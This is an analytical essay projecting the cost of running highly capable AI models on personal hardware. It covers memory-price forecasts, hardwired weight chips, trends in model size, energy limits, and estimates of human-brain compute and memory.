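Prices could level off well before supply catches up. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists price rises of 10–15% for the last quarter of 2026, followed by 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% for the four quarters of 2027. Compounded, these rises would leave DRAM 19–51% more expensive at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. A week later, GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026) reported that TrendForce had trimmed its 2027 outlook and that DDR4 was getting cheaper on the open market, while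 DDR5 was still rising. None of these forecasts predicts a return to 2025 prices by the end of 2027.

### Why the shortage helps hardwired chips

Logic factories like TSMC's make hardwired chips, so the weights don't compete for DRAM wafers. Logic wafers are getting more expensive too, but by single-digit percentages. A machine with hardwired weights still needs some DRAM for its KV cache. Eight gigabytes cost about $120 at the third quarter's average of $1.90 per gigabit, or $15 per gigabyte. Storing Kimi K2's weights in DRAM would cost $7,900 at that price.

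The table shows what it costs to store a billion weights at 4 bits each, which takes half a gigabyte.

| Storage | Price per gigabyte | Cost per billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 kit, August 2025 | $3 | $1.50 |
| DDR5 kit, August 2026 | $17.50 | $8.70 |
| HBM4, TrendForce's range for 2027 | $24–44 | $12–22 |
| Hardwired, at the HC1's density | | $45 |
| Hardwired, at Taalas's target of 20 billion per chip | | $18 |

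The last row assumes that the new chip costs as much as the HC1. The hardwired figures also include the cost of the arithmetic circuits, while a machine with DRAM or HBM needs a separate processor.

In August 2025, hardwired storage cost about 30 times as much as desktop memory. A year later it cost about five times as much, because memory prices had risen while silicon had become no cheaper. Desktop memory would have to reach $90 per gigabyte to cost as much as storage on the HC1. But if Taalas meets its target, hardwired weights would cost about the same as weights in HBM4, so the memory shortage may make them attractive in data centres long before it makes them attractive in desktop computers. That advantage would disappear quickly if memory prices collapsed, and hardwired chips take so long to develop that designers have to rely on forecasts of those prices.

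### New kinds of memory

High-bandwidth flash could change the comparison most. Ma and Patterson report that flash capacity still doubles every three years, and flash has long cost far less per bit than DRAM. One stack could hold nearly all of Kimi K2, and the owner could still replace the model. Its bandwidth of 1,638 gigabytes a second would be just enough to generate 100 tokens a second.

Flash takes a few microseconds or more to start each read, and it fetches data in blocks of about 4,096 bytes. Neither is a serious problem for one copy of the model. An expert in Kimi K2 fills about 22 megabytes, so reads are much longer than a block. Even a 5-microsecond wait in each of 61 layers would add only 0.3 milliseconds to the 10 milliseconds that each token takes.

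All of this is still a proposal. SanDisk said in 2025 that it aimed to deliver first samples in the second half of 2026, and samples are a long way from a cheap part for personal computers. The shortage affects flash too. TrendForce expected contract prices to rise 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

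Stacking memory on logic shortens the path each bit travels. Since 2022, AMD has sold desktop processors with an extra SRAM chip bonded to the main one, so the manufacturing method works at consumer prices for small amounts of memory. Stacking DRAM with an AI processor is less mature. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting the arithmetic into the bottom chip of an HBM stack would cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth. Custom stacks could offer more bandwidth but would be harder to cool. Neither design makes memory cheaper per bit, so stacking helps with speed and energy more than with the cost of a large model.

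Samsung, SK Hynix and the startup UPMEM have gone further and built memory chips with small processors inside, which gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. Ma and Patterson doubt that the chips suit data centres, because software has to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact, and the processors take up space that could hold memory. They consider the chips more plausible for mobile devices, which serve one user and run smaller models. A personal machine would also serve one user, but these chips have fewer suppliers than ordinary DRAM and cost more per gigabyte.

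### AI tools for chip design

Cheaper design would mainly reduce the one-time cost. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and Google has used it for its own AI chips. A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego tested the published method in 2023 and found that older methods often did as well or better. Google disputes the test. Even if the system is as good as Google claims, arranging blocks is only one part of designing a chip.

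Taalas's software turns a set of weights into a hardwired chip design in about a week, so most of the work that changes with each model is already automated. Better tools could still reduce engineering costs, which matter mainly for chips that sell in small numbers, but they wouldn't change the price of masks and wafers. AI would lower the cost per weight more if it found denser circuits, but nobody has demonstrated a large gain of that kind for hardwired models.

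### How much energy can still fall

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives two inconsistent rates for energy efficiency. It says that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year and that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, but doubling in 2.7 years means growth of only 29% a year. The higher rate matches Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). In Epoch's own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is a gain of about 32% a year and closer to the lower rate.

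Physics sets a distant floor. Landauer's bound is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The HC1 uses about 12 millijoules for the 16 billion operations each token requires. That is 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 260 million times the minimum. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because one operation erases many bits and real circuits need far more than the minimum to work reliably.

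Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a more practical estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. They added up the least energy needed to switch the transistors and charge the wires, plus the energy lost to current leaking through idle circuits. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. If efficiency grows 40% a year, chips would reach that limit around 2039, or around 2044 if it grows 29% a year. The uncertainty is large, but energy probably won't stop progress within ten years.

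A desktop could already cool the hardware running even the conventional model with a trillion weights, so heat isn't the main obstacle for a hardwired desktop machine.

### How far hardwired storage could go

Silicon area is a closer limit. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, or 6.6 per weight. If a designer could cut that to one, the same area would hold 6.6 times as many weights. A 2-nanometre process has about 2.8 times the density of the HC1's 6-nanometre one, but its wafers cost 2.2 to 3 times as much. Together, the two changes would cut the cost per weight by a factor of six to eight, to about $5 to $7 per billion weights. If no chips were lost to defects, the cost would fall to between $2.40 and $3.20.

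A working chip would have to cost more than these figures, since it also needs adders, control circuits and memory for the cache. Even these figures are higher than the $1.50 that desktop memory cost before the shortage. To lower the cost, a designer would have to use fewer bits per weight or stack many layers of storage in one chip, as flash makers do.

### Yearly rates

The rates below are judgements based on these trends. They give the yearly growth in how many weights a dollar's worth of hardware can store and in how many times per second it can use a weight.

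| | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a weight | 5% a year | 15% a year | 30% a year |
| Gain after 5 and 10 years | 1.3 and 1.6 times | 2 and 4 times | 3.7 and 14 times |
| Using a weight | 10% a year | 25% a year | 49% a year |
| Gain after 5 and 10 years | 1.6 and 2.6 times | 3.1 and 9.3 times | 7.3 and 54 times |

For storage, the slow rate is what a hardwired chip would gain from new manufacturing processes alone. The central rate is close to recent growth in DRAM density and would bring a hardwired chip to Taalas's target in six or seven years. The fast rate is slightly above flash's doubling every three years and depends on high-bandwidth flash succeeding or hardwired circuits becoming much denser.

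The slow and central rates for use are the ones Matsuoka assumes for the cost of arithmetic. The slow rate assumes that the shortage lasts until 2030, and the central rate assumes that memory prices return to normal from 2028. The fast rate is Epoch's recent 49%, which would require bandwidth to keep up with arithmetic. Epoch finds that energy efficiency has improved at about the same rate as performance per dollar, so the slow and central rates also roughly apply to energy, but the fast rate would be too optimistic.

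Ten years of progress would lower the HC1's cost of $45 per billion weights to about $28 at the slow rate, $11 at the central rate and $3.30 at the fast rate. The $3.30 figure is almost at the limit for a chip with a single layer of transistors, so reaching it would require a new kind of storage.

For DRAM, the starting price matters as much as the rate of progress. A projection for 2028 should probably start from the shortage price of about $8.70 per billion weights, while one for the late 2030s could start from the 2025 price of $1.50. The shortage price is almost six times higher, a gap that would take more than five years to close at the fast rate.

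## Project how small a capable model can become

At the central rate, a dollar's worth of hardware will store four times as many weights in ten years. If developers also learn to reach the same ability with fewer weights, the cost of a running copy could fall much faster. Published figures on such progress are easy to misread because they measure three different things: the arithmetic needed to train a model to a given ability, the number of weights a model of that ability has, and the number of tokens it writes per task. Training is over before anyone makes the chip, so reducing the arithmetic it takes doesn't by itself reduce the hardware a buyer needs. A smaller model needs less silicon, and a model that writes fewer tokens can run on a slower chip.

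Epoch AI found that average output length grew 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. A model that became ten times smaller in a year but wrote five times as much would only halve the computation per answer. But output may be growing more slowly, or even shrinking, at a fixed level of ability. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, reported in April that small open models answering without extended reasoning match the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year earlier.

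### The densing law

The best-known measurement of size comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's capability density as:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the model's actual parameters

A model with 3 billion parameters that scores as well as a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To find out what the reference model would need, the team trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. It then fitted a formula for their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the correct answers to test questions:

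loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit supplies the other values. A second, S-shaped curve converts loss into a benchmark score. The small models mostly guess on the benchmark, so the team fitted this curve with larger, well-trained models. To rate a new model, the team works backwards from its score to loss to parameters, with D fixed at one trillion tokens.

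Xiao and colleagues rated 29 open models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled every 3.3 months. A later version of the study, covering 51 models up to April 2025, found that it doubled every 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the model size needed for a given level of ability shrinks about 11-fold a year.

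This trend probably can't last. At this rate, Kimi K2's trillion parameters would shrink to about 96 billion in one year, 9 billion in two and less than 1 billion in three. Part of the past growth in density also came from longer training, since Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The formula holds the reference model at one trillion tokens, so training a model on more text is enough to raise its density. That gain is real for someone buying a chip, but developers can't keep multiplying the amount of good text. Xiao and colleagues also concede that some models' training data probably included test questions.

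### Facts shrink much more slowly

A later test, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), found almost no densing for factual knowledge. It asked 201 models roughly 1,300 questions, such as what year a museum was founded or what field a little-known researcher works in. A model can't work out these answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them. Among 93 open models with known sizes, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

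If the densing law applied to facts, scores for models of the same size should rise by about 1.3 points a month. Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month across 100 open models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That adds up to 1.6 points a year, about what a model gains from being 1.25 times as large. At that rate, the size needed to hold a given number of facts falls by a factor of about 1.25 a year, or about 1.8 at the upper end of Li's 95% confidence interval.

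One theoretical reason to expect this is that a model's size limits how much it can store, however well it is trained. In experiments with controlled datasets, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models store at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and that rounding the weights to 8 bits doesn't lower this limit. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Li cites another study that puts the capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter.

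Li found that in a mixture of experts, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did. The idle experts therefore seem to store facts, and a designer can't leave them out without losing those facts.

Li's result is from a preprint, and the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below its predecessor, mostly because it refused to answer many of the obscure questions. If newer open models also refuse more often, the test could understate their progress. The questions are also deliberately trivial. A superhuman lawyer doesn't need to know when a bridge opened, but would need much equally specific knowledge about cases and statutes.

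### Small models that caught up with large ones

Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single consumer GPU to match frontier performance. It assumed weights of about 4 bits and a context of 8,000 tokens, which limits an RTX 4090 to about 28 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 to about 40 billion. It then fitted trend lines to the best models under those limits and to the best models of any size. The average lag was 6.3 to 7.4 months on three measures based on test questions. On LMArena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, it was 12.4 months.

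That was in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no newer edition. The price of the RTX 5090 has at least doubled since then. In a newer Epoch measurement, open models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

Several pairs of models show how much size changed while ability stayed about the same:

| Larger model | Smaller model with a similar score | Months between releases | Size ratio | Measure |
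|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version), about 1,800 billion | Gemma 2, 27 billion | 12 | 67 | LMArena |
| GPT-4o, about 200 billion | QwQ, 33 billion | 10 | 6 | LMArena |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | Qwen 3.5, 35 billion | 7 | 7 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| GLM-5.2, 753 billion | Qwen 3.8, 27 billion | 2 | 28 | Artificial Analysis index |

OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates the size of GPT-4o, and the figure for GPT-4 comes from Epoch's data on consumer GPUs. The ratios are too uneven to give a yearly rate. GPT-4 was probably much larger than it had to be, so much of the 67-fold drop was a one-time correction. The drop from GPT-4o to QwQ is a better guide, but QwQ reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, so QwQ makes up for some of its smaller size by generating more text.

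The 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, also matched an older flagship, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 of August 2025. Qwen scored 144.9 and Opus 144.7 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Both scores are uncertain by several points. At 4 bits per weight, the Qwen model takes up less than 18 gigabytes and would fit on five chips like the HC1. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how large Opus 4.1 is, but it was the company's largest model.

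Qwen 3.8 27B can run on one RTX 5090 with a short context. It scored within one point of both GLM-5.2 and a 1.7-trillion-parameter version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026. By these comparisons, a model for one consumer GPU was only about five months behind the frontier in August.

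But the owner of one card may not get that performance. According to a comment under anana_'s *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, the model used 2.3 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the same score. One comment is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern of smaller models reasoning for longer. The short context on one RTX 5090 could also cut off the longest reasoning.

### Benchmarks flatter small models

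Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. For example, Phi 3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, slightly above GPT-4's 31%. But on LMArena it had 1,201 points to GPT-4's 1,275, a gap at which people would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time.

*How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If shrinking a model without losing real ability also takes twice as long as public benchmarks suggest, the densing law's yearly rate falls from 11-fold to about 3.3-fold, the square root of 11.

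The choice of index matters too. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 matched GPT-5 at its medium setting on the Artificial Analysis index. The 35-billion-parameter version scored five points below GPT-5 on Epoch's index. These results don't contradict each other, since the models are different, but a headline about one model could mislead readers about the other.

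### Cheaper training is not a smaller model

Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the arithmetic needed to train a model to a given level fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI now estimates that it falls about sixfold a year, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale.

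MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold per year by the median of its trend lines, or 60-fold by a weighted average. The estimates use models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each score with the least training compute up to that point. It forecasts about a 20-fold drop for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. These rates are for matching a level someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because followers can copy methods and learn from the leader's outputs.

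None of these figures is a rate of shrinkage. Training arithmetic is proportional to size times training text, so a developer can make it cheaper by using less text and leave the size unchanged. Ho and colleagues allow for this by giving model size and data separate rates of improvement. If the saving came equally from both, the size would fall by the square root of the training gain:

| Training gain per year | Shrinkage per year if size and data fall equally |
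|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times |
| 16 times | 4 times |
| 60 times | 7.7 times |

Developers don't have to split it equally. Many use extra arithmetic in training to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. Epoch finds that the amount of training text per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. It is now about 20 times the ratio that a 2022 study recommended for getting the best model from a training budget. So some models are small because their developers accepted less efficient training.

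The training estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind them could change the estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the gain may come from better data. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) argues that models with small budgets will approach the frontier because the largest models gain less and less from extra training. But that analysis compares training loss at a fixed budget, so it doesn't show how many weights a small-budget model needs.

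Measurements of the money and energy needed to run a model are more useful here. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Excluding those two factors, the fall is about threefold a year, according to their results as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) attributes a threefold gain in accuracy per joule over 16 months, or about 2.3-fold a year, to better models, for models with up to 20 billion active parameters. Both figures combine the effects of active weights and answer length, and a mixture of experts can improve them without storing fewer weights.

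### Distillation, fewer bits and sparsity

DeepSeek used distillation to train a 33-billion-parameter Qwen model on the written reasoning of its much larger R1. The resulting model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47% for Alibaba's chat version of the same Qwen model. A later distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 61%.

Xiao and colleagues, however, found that only one of the pruned or distilled models they rated, Gemma 2 9B, was denser than the larger model it came from. They suspect that developers had not trained the others for long enough. Both findings can be right, because Xiao and colleagues rated models before the final stage of training, and DeepSeek's distillation taught reasoning at that stage. Distillation needs a larger model to learn from, so a distilled superhuman model would probably appear only after someone had built a larger one.

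Further quantisation would save less, because the storage costs calculated so far already assume 4 bits per weight. Switching to three-valued weights, at 1.58 bits each, would save at most another factor of 2.5.

Knowledge capacity also limits how much a model can shrink by using fewer bits per weight. A weight with three possible values can carry at most 1.58 bits, whatever the training method. A model that needs 2 bits of facts per parameter would need at least 27% more three-valued weights to hold the same facts, and more than twice as many if the right figure is 3.6 bits. A 4-bit weight has just enough room for either amount, though a real model wouldn't use every bit perfectly. On a chip like the HC1, which has one transistor per weight, using fewer bits might not save much area.

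Sparsity means many weights are zero or go unused for a given token. The usual form is a mixture of experts, which still requires storing all the weights. Pruning removes weights permanently, which would save silicon in a design like TOM, where zeros need no circuit. But pruned models were among those that Xiao and colleagues found to have lower capability density than the originals.

A looped transformer suits a hardwired chip better. It passes each token through the same layers several times, so it does more arithmetic with fewer stored weights, and a hardwired chip has arithmetic speed to spare. Thinking Machines released an open looped model, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. It scores only 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, so this approach has yet to produce a strong model, though not many models with as few active parameters score higher.

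### How much size can speed buy back?

A small model can also make up for its size by reasoning longer or trying a problem several times. If a large model in a data centre uses 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem, at Kimi K3's speed of 62 tokens a second, it takes about 323 seconds. In the same time, a small model on fast hardwired chips could make many attempts.

Take a 30-billion-parameter model on four chips like the HC1, and assume that its weight circuits can handle 5,000 tokens a second. Also assume that it solves the problem in one attempt out of 20. If its attempts are independent:

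chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

The number of attempts depends mostly on the KV cache, which the chip has to read for every token:

| Cache | Time per attempt | Attempts in 323 seconds | Chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as Llama 3.1 8B's, in memory with 100 GB/s | 266 s | 1 | 5% |
| As small as Muse Glimmer's, in the same memory | 46 s | 7 | 30% |
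| As small as Muse Glimmer's, in SRAM on the chips | 4 s | 80 | 98% |

If a large cache is kept in ordinary memory, the chip's speed brings almost no benefit. The small cache grows to about 350 megabytes at 20,000 tokens, or less than 90 megabytes on each of the four chips, well within the roughly 268 megabytes that the HC1 seems to have. Anyone who wants to trade speed for size therefore needs a compact cache.

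The 98% is optimistic, because a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason. Someone or something also has to recognise the successful attempt. A computer can run tests on a program or check each step of a formal proof, but it can't easily check a legal strategy or a diagnosis. Making 80 attempts also doesn't help if the small model has no chance of solving the problem.

Longer reasoning helps very little with facts. Li found that it added about 2 percentage points, as much as making the model 1.3 times larger.

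### Facts in cheap storage

One way around the knowledge limit is to store facts outside the weights. At 2 bits each, a trillion weights hold at most 250 gigabytes of facts, which would fit on an ordinary solid-state drive. A small model could search the drive when needed. Li cites research showing that looking facts up works for obscure topics where a model's own memory fails. A drive is also easy to update, which would solve one problem with a chip that can't change.

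A hardwired chip would read the search results quickly. Even at the assumed 5,000 tokens a second, the model would read 10,000 tokens of documents in two seconds. An ordinary chip that performs 10 trillion operations a second would need about a minute.

The harder problem is deciding what to look up. An expert who remembers an obscure result may notice that it applies to a new problem, while a model that has never stored it might not search for it. Much of what experts know is also hard to write down as separate facts. External storage should work well for statutes, drug doses and program documentation, but it is much less clear whether it could replace most of the knowledge behind an original scientific idea. A superhuman model would need both kinds of knowledge.

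### Yearly rates of shrinkage

The rates below are judgements about how quickly the total number of weights falls at a fixed level of real ability. The last two rows apply them to a model that starts with a trillion weights.

| | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage per year | 1.25 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Size after 5 years | 330 billion | 31 billion | 7 billion (floor) |
| Size after 10 years | 107 billion | 7 billion (floor) | 7 billion (floor) |

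The slow rate comes from Li's test of facts. It would apply if superhuman ability depended on storing a huge amount of knowledge in the weights. The central rate lies between the 1.7 and 2.4 implied by the lower training estimates. It is slightly below the gains in running cost because those gains also reflect savings that don't reduce storage. The fast rate is a little above the densing law's rate after the correction for public benchmarks. It would require developers to keep finding gains as large as those from longer training and distillation.

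The floor of 7 billion weights is rough. A smaller model might not have room for the contents of English Wikipedia and textbooks, which seems a modest requirement for a system meant to outperform experts in every field. Models would reach the floor in under four years at the fast rate and in about seven at the central rate. A model that relied heavily on external storage could be smaller, while one that needed detailed knowledge of many professions might have to stay far larger.

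These rates start from a model that is already reasonably compact. The first model to reach a new level of capability usually isn't (GPT-4 wasn't, for example), so model size could fall much more in the first year or two.

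## Compare the result with the human brain

The rates in the last two sections come from chips and models that companies have already built. As an independent check, we can compare these chips with the human brain, which produces human-level intelligence on about 20 watts, a tenth of what one HC1 card draws.

That check requires estimates of how much computing the brain does and how much information it stores. Both estimates are rough because neuroscientists still can't record from all of one neuron's inputs at once, and for most parts of the brain they don't know what task the circuits perform.

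### Synapses, spikes and operations

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough for any cognitive task the brain can do. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, through connections called synapses. Carlsmith's main method counts how often a spike reaches a synapse:

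operations per second ≈ synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), explains how he reaches his estimate. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. A simple model of a synapse needs about one operation per spike. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses are more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He expects learning to fit within the same range. He thinks the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, add little because they are mostly slower or less precise.

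He checked this range in three other ways:

- **Scaling up from a part of the brain.** An image classifier that needs 10⁹ operations per picture uses 10¹⁰ a second at a human pace of ten pictures a second. Carlsmith guesses that matching human vision would take 10 to 1,000 times as much, and that this task occupies between 0.003% and 1% of the brain. The results run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. A similar calculation from the retina gives anything from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on how much the retina does.
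- **Physical limits.** An ideal computer running on 20 watts could do about 10²¹ eight-bit operations a second before it reached Landauer's bound.
- **Communication.** AI Impacts, a research group, compared the brain's internal traffic with that of supercomputers and arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith did not check this estimate.

Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10%. The minimum could be lower, because the brain is only one way of doing the work.

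At full speed, the HC1 does about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a single existing chip is already within Carlsmith's range for the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 37 times as many operations per joule as the HC1.

### Byrnes's case for one gaming PC

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) uses Carlsmith's work to argue for a much stronger conclusion. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) here as the ability to invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and asks what hardware would run such a system three years after the method for building it became widely known. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 would run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a top gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

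He treats the brain's computing as an upper limit on what an AI should need, because an AI could copy the brain's method if nobody found a better one.

For arithmetic, he uses the lower end of Carlsmith's inputs. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better estimate than 10¹⁵, and that the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 than to 1 spike a second. He also allows only one operation per spike, because some models of neurons reduce what happens at a synapse to simple AND and OR logic. That gives at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, compared with the 8.3 × 10¹³ an RTX 4090 can do.

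Byrnes considers even this figure very conservative, because it is based on imitating neurons. A laptop takes orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. He would reduce the figure by perhaps another factor of 100 for an AI that used the brain's learning methods without simulating its cells, though he doesn't justify that number.

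His memory estimate is more surprising:

1. At least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge that language models also have, such as vocabulary and facts.
2. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, would probably compress to about 100 gigabytes, and Byrnes guesses that it knows 100 times as much of this material as any person does.
3. A person's share is then about 1 gigabyte, or roughly 10 billion bits.
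4. If the rest of the cortex is similar, the whole stores about 10 gigabytes, or at most 100 billion bits.

As a cross-check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes.

This works out to one bit for every thousand synapses. Byrnes thinks this is mainly because synapses calculate as well as store information. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand calculations, it may need a thousand synapses for it, whereas a computer can store one copy and read it each time. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes about 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that the brain uses more than a small part of its memory at once, since people often need a reminder before they recall something.

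### The corrections

In June 2024, Byrnes weakened the memory claim, raising the figure from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that their text would take up about 3 gigabytes when compressed, and possibly much more, because Peek also memorised telephone books.

Byrnes also conceded that he had confused useful information with the capacity to store it. A learning system may need spare room to keep track of huge numbers of unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be right. This would explain why developers often get better results by training a large model and distilling it into a small one than by training a small one directly.

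He kept his 75% and 85%, saying he had left enough margin. That margin seems too small if the true figure is near the new limit. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would not fit, and even with enough memory the card could read all 100 gigabytes only ten times a second. His answer depends on most of the information being unused at any moment, like the idle experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

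An addition from December 2025 supports the arithmetic side with a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC, while less exact imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Copying every detail therefore took over 100 times the clock speed of copying the useful behaviour.

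### What the memory estimates would cost

A hundred billion bits is 12.5 gigabytes, or 25 billion weights at 4 bits each. At the HC1's density of 29 to 59 megabits per square millimetre, storing that would take 1,700 to 3,400 square millimetres of silicon. The table compares the brain estimates with two current models. It uses the HC1's figures of 8 billion weights and $359 per chip, and the August 2026 desktop memory price of $17.50 per gigabyte.

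| What the machine stores | Weights at 4 bits | Memory | Chips like the HC1 | Cost of those chips | Cost as desktop memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 limit | 25 billion | 12.5 GB | 4 | $1,400 | $220 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 4 | $1,400 | $240 |
| Byrnes, 2024 limit | 200 billion | 100 GB | 25 | $9,000 | $1,750 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 350 | $126,000 | $24,500 |
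| One weight per synapse | 100 trillion | 50,000 GB | 12,500 | $4.5 million | $875,000 |

At the 2023 limit, a complete hardwired machine would sell for about $3,100, the same as the Qwen machine, before adding its share of the one-time cost. At the 2024 limit, the chips alone would cost more than a personal computer.

The conversion assumes that every stored bit holds a full bit of information, but in real models it holds less. Models in the controlled experiments stored 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, 100 billion bits would need 50 billion weights, which would require seven chips.

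### Does a computer need to match the synapses?

Most of the disagreement is about the gap between the first and last rows of the table. Jacob Cannell read a draft of the post and objected, as Byrnes understood him, that the brain may spread its knowledge over many synapses to save computation, so a compact version would need far more arithmetic.

Byrnes replied by comparing GPT-3 with a human thought. Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations. If a thought lasts 0.3 seconds and occupies a tenth of a brain that does 10¹⁴ operations a second, it takes 3 × 10¹² operations, ten times as many. The compact system therefore seems to use less arithmetic than the brain. But this assumes that one pass through GPT-3 is worth about as much as one human thought, which nobody knows how to test.

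A commenter under the post raised a more practical problem, which is that GPUs reach their rated speed only on dense tables of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. Filling the gaps with zeros would raise the requirement from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. A GPU serving one stream would also have to fetch about one byte per operation, which is 100 times the bandwidth of an RTX 4090. Memory bandwidth also limits the speed of a language model on a desktop. The comment is a good objection to using a GPU to imitate the brain synapse by synapse.

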